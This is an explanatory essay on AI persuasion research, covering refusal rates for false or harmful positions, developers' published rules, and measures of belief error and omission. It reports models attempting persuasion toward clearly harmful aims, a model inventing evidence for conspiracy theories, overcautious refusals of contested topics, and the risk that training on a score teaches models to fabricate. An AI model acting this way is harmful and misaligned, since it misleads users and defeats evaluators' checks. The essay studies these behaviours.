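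Evidence for a position seems to affect persuasiveness more when an opponent is present, provided the opponent can find the weakness in a bad case and explain it in a way the listener can check. This is easiest when the weakness is a missing quotation or a single wrong step. When both sides of a contested question have good evidence, an opponent may make each side less persuasive without showing that either is right. These experiments mainly measured which answer the judge chose, so they provide little evidence on whether facing an opponent also makes a persuader's own claims more accurate.

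## What AI models do when asked to argue a false position

Debate experiments need models that will defend a wrong answer when researchers assign one, but developers may want their models to behave differently outside the laboratory. A model asked to argue a false position can refuse, add a caveat, argue only as far as the evidence allows, present both sides or comply fully. The table shows how each response would probably affect a persuasion experiment.

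| Response | Persuasion effect | Claim-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | About zero | Few or no claims to score |
| Argue, with a caveat | Depends on the caveat | Little changed |
| Argue only what the evidence allows | Smaller | High |
| Present both sides | Zero, or towards the other side | High |
| Comply fully | Usually largest | Usually lowest |

A caveat that only calls an argument one-sided may do little to weaken it. Costello and colleagues found that advance warning didn't weaken debunking, though they didn't test this with false positions. A caveat that adds a decisive missing fact, such as that dihydrogen monoxide is water, can weaken an argument much more. Presenting both sides can also work against whoever assigned the position, since a listener who hears all the evidence will usually turn against a false answer.

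Refusals can make a model's average results misleading. Suppose a model argues for 100 positions, half of them well supported and half false. It moves listeners by 10 points on every position, and its accuracy is 90% on the well-supported positions and 60% on the false ones, for an average of 75%. The developer then trains it to refuse every false position, without changing how it argues the others. If researchers count a refusal as no change in belief, the average effect drops to 5 points and accuracy rises to 90%, so the model seems to have lost half its persuasiveness in becoming more accurate. If they leave the refusals out, the average effect stays at 10 points, and the model seems to have become more accurate without losing any persuasiveness.

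Models that switch sides, as GPT-5.2 often did with conspiracy theories, distort the average even more because they move people's beliefs away from the assigned position. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting how often each model attempted its assignment and comparing models only on positions that they all argued for.

### Measuring whether a model tries

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which measures how often models try to persuade. It covers 100 topics in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and aims that nearly everyone would consider harmful, such as mass murder.

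Researchers give the tested model a statement and instruct it to persuade someone of it. Another model plays that person, whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. A third model labels whether each of the tested model's messages is an attempt to persuade, and a fourth identifies refusals. An attempt is any message apparently meant to influence what the person believes or plans to do, whether or not it works. Because no human has to hear the arguments, researchers can test topics that would be unethical to try on real participants.

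The evaluator agreed with the majority verdict of three human labellers on 84% of a sample that left out the obvious refusals. It couldn't reliably grade on a 100-point scale how hard a model was trying to persuade, so Kowal and colleagues used a yes-or-no score for whether the model tried. A careful case built from true facts therefore gets the same score as one built from invented ones.

In the first round of conversation, every model tried to persuade on all the harmless topics. Most also did so on nearly all the controversial issues and conspiracy theories. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused any controversial issues, and these three and Llama 3.1 8B refused some conspiracy theories.

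The models differed much more on the clearly harmful topics. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100, but refused every direct request from the researchers to help with the same acts. Its safeguards were evidently better at blocking requests for help with a crime than requests to persuade someone to commit one. Qwen3-32B often neither attempted persuasion nor refused. For example, it would discuss how police investigate a crime instead of recommending it.

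*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models in February 2026. The table combines its results with the earlier ones.

| Model | Refused conspiracy theories | Attempted clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost never | 59% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Almost never | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost never | 35% |
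| GPT-5.1 | 15–20% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15–20% | Under 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Almost never | Almost always |

OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly eliminated their models' attempts to persuade on the harmful topics, but the models still argued for most conspiracy theories. The refusals seem to depend much more on how harmful a position is than on whether it is false. The evaluation can't confirm this, because it sorts topics by their impact and by whether they concern facts or opinions, not by truth. To test it, researchers would need to add positions that are false but harmless, such as wrong answers to quiz questions.

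Attempt rates also depend on the model version and settings. Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90% of the harmful topics when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length, while the setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 argued for most conspiracy theories in this test, but its successor, GPT-5.2, promoted only 21% of the theories in Costello and colleagues' experiment. The prompts and theories also differed, which may explain some of the gap. Results like these go out of date quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT a month after the test, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

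### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. The table compares OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). A developer, which Anthropic calls an operator, is a business that builds a product on the model.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A user requests a one-sided argument | The model should generally write it | Claude can write it, and this doesn't count as lying |
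| Caveats | Used in some examples and not in others | Added by default to persuasive essays, but a user can turn them off |
| False claims | Forbidden by default, but an explicit instruction can override this | Allowed in role-play or when a user asks for them, but an operator can't have Claude deceive users with false information |
| A business wants one-sided answers | Broadly allowed, even if users don't know | Allowed in cases such as debate practice |
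| A user asks about a contested issue without requesting a side | Describe the main views, usually without taking a stance | Offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views |

OpenAI illustrates its rules with three sample requests and treats refusing any of them as a mistake. If asked to argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model should simply make the case. If asked to argue that Stalin was a good leader, it should first mention the millions of deaths his regime caused and then argue the position. If a user writes that taxes are bad and adds "Change my mind", the model should try.

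Both companies' rules also cover paltering. OpenAI says its models shouldn't, by default, deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding, which it counts as a lie of omission. Anthropic tells Claude never to create a false impression through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". These standards are stricter than the truth constraint in the conspiracy experiments, because GPT-4o could mostly satisfy that constraint while still promoting the theory.

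The companies differ most on what a business may ask for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and it relies partly on separate usage policies that let it act against developers who deceive people. Anthropic puts more of the responsibility on the model, since Claude is supposed to refuse a developer who wants it to mislead users in ways that could harm them.

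AI models don't always follow their developers' written rules. Anthropic's rules seem to forbid promoting conspiracy theories with invented evidence, but Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always complied with a prompt from Costello and colleagues that allowed it. GPT-5.2 usually didn't comply, even though OpenAI's rules give developers more freedom. OpenAI's separate ban on large-scale manipulation might justify that.

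*SpecEval* (2025) tested such gaps more systematically, using language models to judge 16 models against published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on an earlier set of Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. These aims may conflict, because a model that readily argues for any view is also useful to someone running a covert campaign.

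OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since October 2025. OpenAI says the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

### Writing an essay and persuading the user

Anthropic bases its rule about essays on a distinction between sincere and performative assertions. A sincere assertion presents a claim as what the speaker believes. An assertion is performative if both speaker and listener know that it doesn't directly express the speaker's views. A student who asks Claude for an essay defending the three-storey limit knows why the essay is one-sided. A voter who asks a chatbot about housing and gets the same text has no reason to expect that it leaves out the opposing arguments.

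Knowing this gives the student some protection, as it did the suspicious listener in the 20-fact model. The student usually won't know how many facts are missing, but will know to look for them.

However, a student who knows that an essay is one-sided may still not know which of its statistics are real. A model can reasonably leave out the opposing case when a user asks it to, but it shouldn't invent evidence unless the user wants fiction or satire.

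The student might also delete any caveat and post the essay online. The student knew the writing was performative, but readers who don't know how it was written would think it sincere. Anthropic treats this as a question of harm rather than of Claude's honesty. Claude should consider how likely and how serious the harm would be, and imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same request. Most people who want an essay on building heights have ordinary reasons. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for requesting 500 differently worded posts in the voices of local residents.

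### The case for one-sided advocacy

Plenty of useful work requires a good argument for a position that may be wrong. A teacher may want the best case for each side of a historical dispute, and a student practicing debate needs an opponent who won't concede. Lawyers argue for clients whatever they think of the case, because courts work better when each side has an advocate.

One-sided arguments also help people understand their opponents. Someone who supports rent control will learn more from a strong case against it than from a summary that gives each side two cautious sentences. The same goes for false positions. A doctor who often sees patients with a mistaken belief about vaccines may want to hear the most convincing case for it before responding.

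Supervising AI through debate also depends on models being willing to argue for answers they think are wrong, since judges were usually more accurate when a second AI argued against the first. Models that refused to defend such answers would also refuse when they were mistaken and the answer was right, which is when a judge most needs to hear the other side.

None of this justifies giving a one-sided case to people who haven't asked for one. They don't know to discount it, and participants in the conspiracy and quiz experiments often didn't notice when an AI was misleading them.

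Another reason for limits is that a chatbot can talk to millions of people in a day and adapt its case to each of them, whereas a human campaigner can talk to a few dozen. Requiring accuracy reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to present. The simplest additional safeguard is to tell people that the chatbot is arguing for one side and who chose that side. They may still be persuaded, but they can look for the opposing case.

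### Who decides which positions deserve an advocate

If a developer let a model argue only for positions it judges to be well supported, the model would become the arbiter of disputes over contested positions. The restriction would do little harm if it excluded only claims like the one that the Moon landings were faked.

If a model assigns a 55% probability to the claim that minimum wages help the poor, this rule would have it argue only for that claim, on a judgement barely better than a coin toss. Everyone who uses the model would get the same decision, and other leading models may share its mistakes because the few companies that build them train them on much of the same text. On questions that depend on values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, the model would have no correct answer to find.

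OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) shows a similar concern about the company's own power. OpenAI cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons not to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's views.

But a model can't avoid the problem by being neutral, because people disagree about what neutral means. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that an answer can seem neutral from one political perspective and biased from another, so developers can only approximate neutrality. OpenAI wants its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted it is and how much evidence supports it, so even a balanced answer requires the model to judge both.

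The best approach is to check the accuracy of each claim rather than the conclusion. A model can argue for either side of a contested question on request, provided it uses only accurate claims, makes clear that the case is one-sided and follows the same rules for both sides. In an argument about minimum wages, for example, it has to check whether a review found what the user wants to cite, but it doesn't have to decide whether minimum wages are good policy. A model that helps both sides in this way will still make a weaker case for the side with less evidence, because it has fewer accurate claims to use.

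Developers can check whether a model treats both sides alike by requesting an essay for each side and comparing the refusals, caveats and effort. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts unjustified refusals as bias, along with one-sided coverage that the user didn't request.

A model that follows these rules would seldom need to say who is right, because people rarely ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only 0.01% of US conversations, or roughly one in 50 of those about elections. More often, they asked things like where a candidate stood on an issue. The figures come from Anthropic's consumer app, so they may not reflect how businesses use Claude to talk to voters.

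Someone still has to decide which positions count as contested, and some cases will be close. A model trained to refuse anything resembling a conspiracy theory might refuse to argue that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory by accident, a possibility informed people still debate. If the model instead made the case and added that the evidence is disputed, a developer's misjudgment would do much less harm, because the user would still get the argument, with an unnecessary caveat.

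## Measuring support for the position alongside accuracy of the claims

Conversations with almost the same accuracy score can move people's beliefs in opposite directions. Costello and colleagues required GPT-4o to be truthful and found that its claims were almost as accurate when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them. But belief in the theories rose by about 5 points after it argued for them and fell by 11 after it argued against them. Nearly all the theories were false, so the chatbot arguing for them moved people away from the evidence, yet an evaluator who measured only claim-level accuracy would rate it as almost as good a source of information as the one arguing against them.

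### True stories that put people off vaccines

The best estimate of how much harm such an evaluator could miss comes from a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They examined links about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. Fact-checkers had flagged some of these links as misinformation. Others cast doubt on the vaccines but were not flagged, and many of those came from mainstream newspapers.

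MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. The researchers showed thousands of survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured how each changed their intention to get vaccinated. The factor that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested the vaccine could harm someone's health. The researchers then used ratings from other participants and language-processing software to predict the effects of all 13,206 widely viewed links, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

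Flagged links did more harm per view, but few people saw them. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, they got 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or one view for every 27 of Facebook's roughly 233 million US users. Seeing a false claim lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 points, which would average 0.06 points per user. The researchers estimated 0.05 points for flagged links and 2.28 points, 46 times as much, for unflagged sceptical stories.

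The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story with 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Its headline accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine and that the Centers for Disease Control was investigating. The article explained that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline while scrolling never open the article.

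The 46-fold difference is a prediction about what people intended to do, and nobody observed whether they got vaccinated. Unflagged links can also be inaccurate, since fact-checkers can't review every link. Websites with low credibility ratings got 5.1% of the views, far more than the flagged links did, so false stories that nobody had flagged may have caused some of the harm. The *Tribune* headline still shows the problem, because a fact-checker would pass every part of it and could object only by asking how well the evidence supported the conclusion readers were likely to draw, that the vaccine was dangerous for healthy people.

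### Where a benchmark could come from

To answer that question, an evaluator needs a benchmark, which is an estimate of position-level support, expressed as a probability.

An answer key is the most reliable benchmark, and it can reveal what a persuasion effect hides. In Jones and colleagues' first quiz experiment, participants initially answered half of the discussed questions correctly. Their final conversation was about a question they had felt very unsure of. Afterward they were 76% confident on average but only 47% of them were right, so the conversation had made them much more confident but no more accurate. Unfortunately, people seldom argue about questions that have an answer key, and the model's own answer to such questions is usually the right one.

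Surveys of experts cover many more questions, but the results depend on who counts as an expert and how the question is worded, as the two conflicting surveys of economists on minimum wages showed. The share of experts who agree with a claim also isn't the probability that it's true. If every expert in a field is 70% sure of a claim, a yes-or-no survey will show 100% agreement.

Medicine has a more careful method. A *systematic review* collects every study that meets criteria set in advance, which makes it hard to leave out unfavourable ones. Many reviewers then rate the evidence with a system called GRADE, which the World Health Organization and many other bodies use. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of "high" certainty, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers lower the rating if the studies were badly run, had conflicting results, had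 too few participants or did not directly address the question, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low.

A GRADE rating describes how far to trust an estimate, so it isn't a probability. "Low certainty" evidence that a drug works might justify a probability of 30% or 60%, and someone has to choose the number. The method also needs a body of studies to review, which some claims lack, such as the claim that the Moon landings were faked.

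For a question about the future, the evaluator can wait and see what happens. The outcome settles whether the position was true, but not whether the evidence supported it at the time, since a position with a 30% chance of being true still turns out true three times in ten. A forecaster's long record is more informative than a single outcome. If the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, their probabilities are a reasonable benchmark for questions that are still open. But many disputes never get a clear resolution.

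The easiest option is to ask a language model how likely the position is to be true, without giving it a side to argue. This works for almost any position, but the model may make the same mistakes as the persuader, especially if both are the same model.

Models can also confuse repetition with evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) tested four small models and reported that repeating a record shifted their decisions by 14 to 49 percentage points. Separate pieces of evidence shifted decisions by only 1 to 12 points more than the copies did. A false story that hundreds of websites have reprinted could therefore distort the benchmark.

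Software can remove many of the copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two detectors recognised 96% and 99% of the reprints of real news articles that carried true claims. But the filtering also made two small AI judges accept fewer true claims, by 2 points for one and 10 for the other. It did nothing to stop colluding sources.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that when evidence is mixed, AI judges too rarely choose verdicts favouring neither side, even when their instructions allow them. An evaluator who relied on such a judge might get a confident benchmark for a question that deserves a score near the middle. Letting the judge search the web doesn't solve this. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) concludes that models need selected background material to check political claims reliably, even when they can reason at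 length and search the web.

### Did the listener move closer to the evidence?

Once there is a benchmark, an evaluator can measure whether a conversation made someone's belief more or less accurate. Call the benchmark probability c, the listener's belief before the conversation b0 and their belief afterwards b1, all between 0 and 1. The change in the listener's error is

|b1 − c| − |b0 − c|

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever direction it is in. A negative result means that the listener moved closer to the benchmark.

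Suppose c is 0.05 for a conspiracy theory and a listener starts at 0.55, an error of 0.50. A conversation that adds 5 points leaves them at 0.60, so their error grows by 0.05. One that removes 11 points leaves them at 0.44, so their error shrinks by 0.11. These changes are roughly the average results of the truth-constrained experiment. The measure distinguishes the two conversations, which claim-level accuracy couldn't do.

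With mixed evidence, the answer depends heavily on c. The table shows the change in error, in points, for the same two conversations.

| Benchmark (c) | Conversation adds 5 points | Conversation removes 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +5 | −11 |
| 0.45 | +5 | −9 |
| 0.50 | +5 | +1 |
| 0.55 | +5 | +11 |
| 0.60 | −5 | +11 |

A conversation reduces error only if c is closer to the listener's final belief than to their starting belief. The cutoff is halfway between the two, at 0.575 for the conversation that adds 5 points and 0.495 for the one that removes 11. If c is between those values, both conversations make the listener less accurate, because their starting belief was already about right.

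This gives a simple way to handle uncertainty about the benchmark. If fact-checkers put a theory between 0.01 and 0.20, the whole range is below both dividing lines, so it doesn't matter which value is correct. If the range for a claim about minimum wages is 0.35 to 0.65, the evaluator can't tell whether either conversation helped, and should report that.

The range can also change within days. When Costello and colleagues had an AI dispute theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, the public still knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. An evaluator would have to give the benchmark's date and recalculate the result as evidence came in.

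Error has to be calculated for each listener before averaging. If two listeners start at 0.35 and 0.75 on a question where c is 0.55, their average belief is exactly right, though each is wrong by 20 points. A conversation that brings both to 0.55 removes all their error, but the usual persuasion effect is zero because their average belief hasn't changed.

Even a large fall in error doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge at first thinks every defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty and acquits them all. If c is 1 for guilty defendants and 0 for innocent ones, the prosecutor's investigation reduces the judge's average error from 42 points to 30. Yet the judge still gets 30% of verdicts wrong, and the mistakes are now all convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

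A conversation can also affect beliefs that it never mentioned. Costello and colleagues found that arguing for or against one conspiracy theory moved belief in others in the same direction. They also report that people who had talked with a debunking AI about theories of the first Trump assassination attempt were later less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second, although they consider the evidence for such spillovers weak. Spillover from debunking is a benefit if the other theories are false, but it adds to people's error if it makes them dismiss real conspiracies too. A test of a single belief won't detect that error.

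### What the message leaves out

The change in error depends on the audience. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. Evaluators therefore also need a way to score the message itself.

One measure of omission is the share of supporting facts a message includes minus the share of opposing facts it includes. Giannouris and colleagues use it in their test with six supplied facts. It can identify a message that only looks balanced, as in the 40-fact example, where the advocate presented 12 of the 16 facts for the false answer but only 8 of the 24 against it. The score there is 75% minus 33%, or 42 points. Evaluators should also give important facts more weight. Otherwise, leaving out that dihydrogen monoxide is water would count no more than leaving out that it rusts metal.

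A message can include every fact and still mislead. In one of the slanted summaries that Giannouris and colleagues collected, a model described an insurance plan's refusal to cover most out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net".

To test whether readers noticed such slants, they took the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. Each pair had a neutral summary and one written with a goal. Two judges compared the summaries in every pair, seeing all the facts but not which summary was which. In 80% of judgements on the high-scoring pairs and 50% on the low-scoring ones, they picked the summary written with a goal as more likely to make someone act. They picked it as giving a better impression than the evidence warranted in 56% and 14% of judgements, respectively. The judges answered the two questions differently, so people can distinguish a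 persuasive summary from a misleading one. With only two judges, though, it isn't clear how widely others would agree.

The standard method of fact-checking chatbots splits a conversation into separate claims, so it may miss a misleading impression that true claims create together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of mathematical methods for fact-checking, explains that even a logically sound claim can mislead when readers infer more than it supports. The mathematical methods work best on arithmetic. One system for checking financial claims accepted none of 600 incorrect ones, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92.

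Some human fact-checkers already penalise omissions. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates a partly accurate statement "half true" if it leaves out important details, and "mostly false" if it ignores critical facts that would give a different impression.

AI systems are getting better at this, at least when they can see what is missing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, built a test from 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture. A preview counted as misleading if someone who saw only the preview would form a substantially different view of the event from someone who read the article. Two AI models labelled the previews, and the researchers kept only those they agreed on. Human reviewers found the labels over 94% accurate. The table shows how several open models did when given both the preview and the article.

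| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained for this task | 88% | 16% |

Half of the previews in the test were misleading. If only one in ten were, the specially trained model would flag 232 of every 1,000 previews, and 88 of those flags (38%) would be correct. The much larger 235B model would miss more misleading previews, but 68% of its flags would be correct. Both would probably do worse on ordinary news, because the researchers had removed the cases on which the labelling models disagreed.

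Finding an omission is harder without a complete source to compare against. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested an automated auditor on climate-policy studies with 11 planted flaws. The auditor found eight and raised no false alarms. The three it missed were all omissions. Its search returned nothing for them, so it gave no verdict. A version that received the full text found all 11. No full text exists for a conversation about a conspiracy theory, so an auditor would first have to assemble the opposing evidence.

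The auditor would then have to decide which omissions matter, since every account leaves something out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight types of omission in news, including missing background, missing comparisons and missing viewpoints. One type, simplifying a complex issue, was more common in real news than in misinformation, so a simple count of omissions would penalise honest summaries. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) more usefully writes out the missing fact, so a person could check whether it is true and whether it would change a reader's impression.

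### How advertising law judges true claims

For decades, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has judged both the impression an ad gives and the evidence behind it. It applies two tests that correspond closely to the missing measurements.

The *net-impression test* concerns what an advertisement as a whole conveys to a reasonable consumer. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) promised to examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text further down may not make up for a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. However, an advertiser isn't responsible for every misunderstanding, such as the statement's example of someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. An omission is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision.

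Under the *substantiation test*, the FTC requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they publish it. The amount of evidence they need depends on factors such as what experts in the field would expect, what the research would cost and how much harm the claim would do if false. If an advertisement says "tests prove" something, the advertiser must have tests that support it.

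The FTC applied both tests to POM Wonderful, a company that sells pomegranate juice. In the appeals court's decision, *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Srinivasan (2015) wrote that the company and its owners had spent over $35 million on research by 2010, sponsoring more than 100 studies. In one study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank the juice for a year, and a measure of plaque in their arteries fell by up to 30%, while plaque increased in nine patients who drank none. Two larger randomized trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo.

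From 2007 to 2009, after both larger trials had finished, POM advertised the 30% figure without mentioning either trial. A fact-checker could have traced the figure to a published study. But the FTC found that the advertisements gave the net impression that science had shown the juice to treat or prevent heart disease. It also found that experts would require at least one well-run randomised trial with a positive result to support that conclusion, and POM didn't have one. The FTC therefore ruled the claims deceptive, and the court agreed.

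The propagandist in the tobacco simulation would also fail the substantiation test, because the test covers unfavourable studies as well as the ones an advocate chooses to quote.

The FTC had also ordered POM to have two randomised trials behind any future claim about disease, but the court struck down the requirement for a second. The court reasoned that one excellent trial can be convincing, and that a blanket rule could keep useful, true information from consumers. A company with weaker evidence can still mention it if an effective disclaimer explains the limits. Calling a study "promising" or "preliminary" isn't enough, but stating that the evidence is inconclusive might be.

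An AI evaluator could follow the same sequence, asking first what a typical listener would conclude and then whether the evidence supports that conclusion. The legal process is far too slow for chatbots. The advertisements began in 2003, the FTC filed its complaint in 2010, and the appeals court ruled in 2015. A chatbot can also tell every listener something different, so there is no single message to examine. And these rules cover claims about products, which the government has much more freedom to regulate than political debate.

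### Objections to scoring positions

Whoever sets the benchmark gains power over what counts as an error. A company or government could use that power to label its critics misleading. Evaluators can reduce it by publishing each listener's beliefs separately from the benchmark, so that anyone can try a different value of c. In the earlier example, a critic who thinks the debunking conversation did harm would have to argue that the theory had at least a 49.5% chance of being true. Evaluators can also name the people who set the benchmark, get estimates from several independent groups and report the full range. But most readers will look only at the headline score, so the default benchmark will still have a lot of influence.

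Experts have also been confidently wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and few believed the Australian researchers who blamed a bacterium. If an evaluator at the time had set c at 0.05 for the bacterial theory, an honest advocate who raised a doctor's belief from 0.10 to 0.30 would have appeared to increase the doctor's error by 20 points. Measured against a later benchmark of 0.95, the same conversation reduced the error by 20 points.

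Reporting a range wouldn't have helped much, because experts who are wrong and confident give a narrow range. Keeping the data and scoring it again later corrects the record, but too late to help the advocate. The FTC faces a similar problem when new evidence shows that an advertiser's claim was true. It still holds that the company broke the law if it had no reasonable basis for the claim at the time, but it often won't bring a case. In AI evaluation, a bad score should lead evaluators to examine the arguments, but it is never enough reason to suppress them.

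Positions that rest on values have no benchmark, and a person's rating of how much they agree with such a position isn't a probability. An evaluator can score only the factual premises, such as the claim that the death penalty deters murder. Advertising law offers a precedent, since the FTC generally leaves honest opinions alone unless a reasonable person would take them as statements of fact.

This answer is incomplete because the choice of premises can be biased. Scoring only the claims about deterrence would test one side's case and ignore the risk of executing innocent people. An advocate who relies entirely on values would also get no score. Evaluators should choose premises from both sides and report how much of the argument their score covers.

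The most serious danger is that developers will train models to get good scores. The belief-error formula ignores what changed the listener's belief. If an honest argument lowers someone's belief in a false theory from 0.55 to 0.44, and an invented document lowers it to 0.10, the invented document earns about four times the reward. Training would teach the model to lie for well-supported positions. Adding a penalty for false claims would help, but the courtroom experiments showed that models can keep inventing evidence despite a penalty.

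If the benchmark is wrong, training would also make the error harder to correct. The model would push millions of people, including some of the experts whose opinions set the next benchmark, towards the same mistaken belief. A developer who later asked the model for a neutral estimate would get the old benchmark back and might take it as independent confirmation.

The best protection is to use the score to evaluate models rather than to train them. Evaluators can keep the test positions secret and get the benchmarks from people or models that had no part in the training. Even then, a developer who tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score is selecting for that score, though much less intensively than training would.
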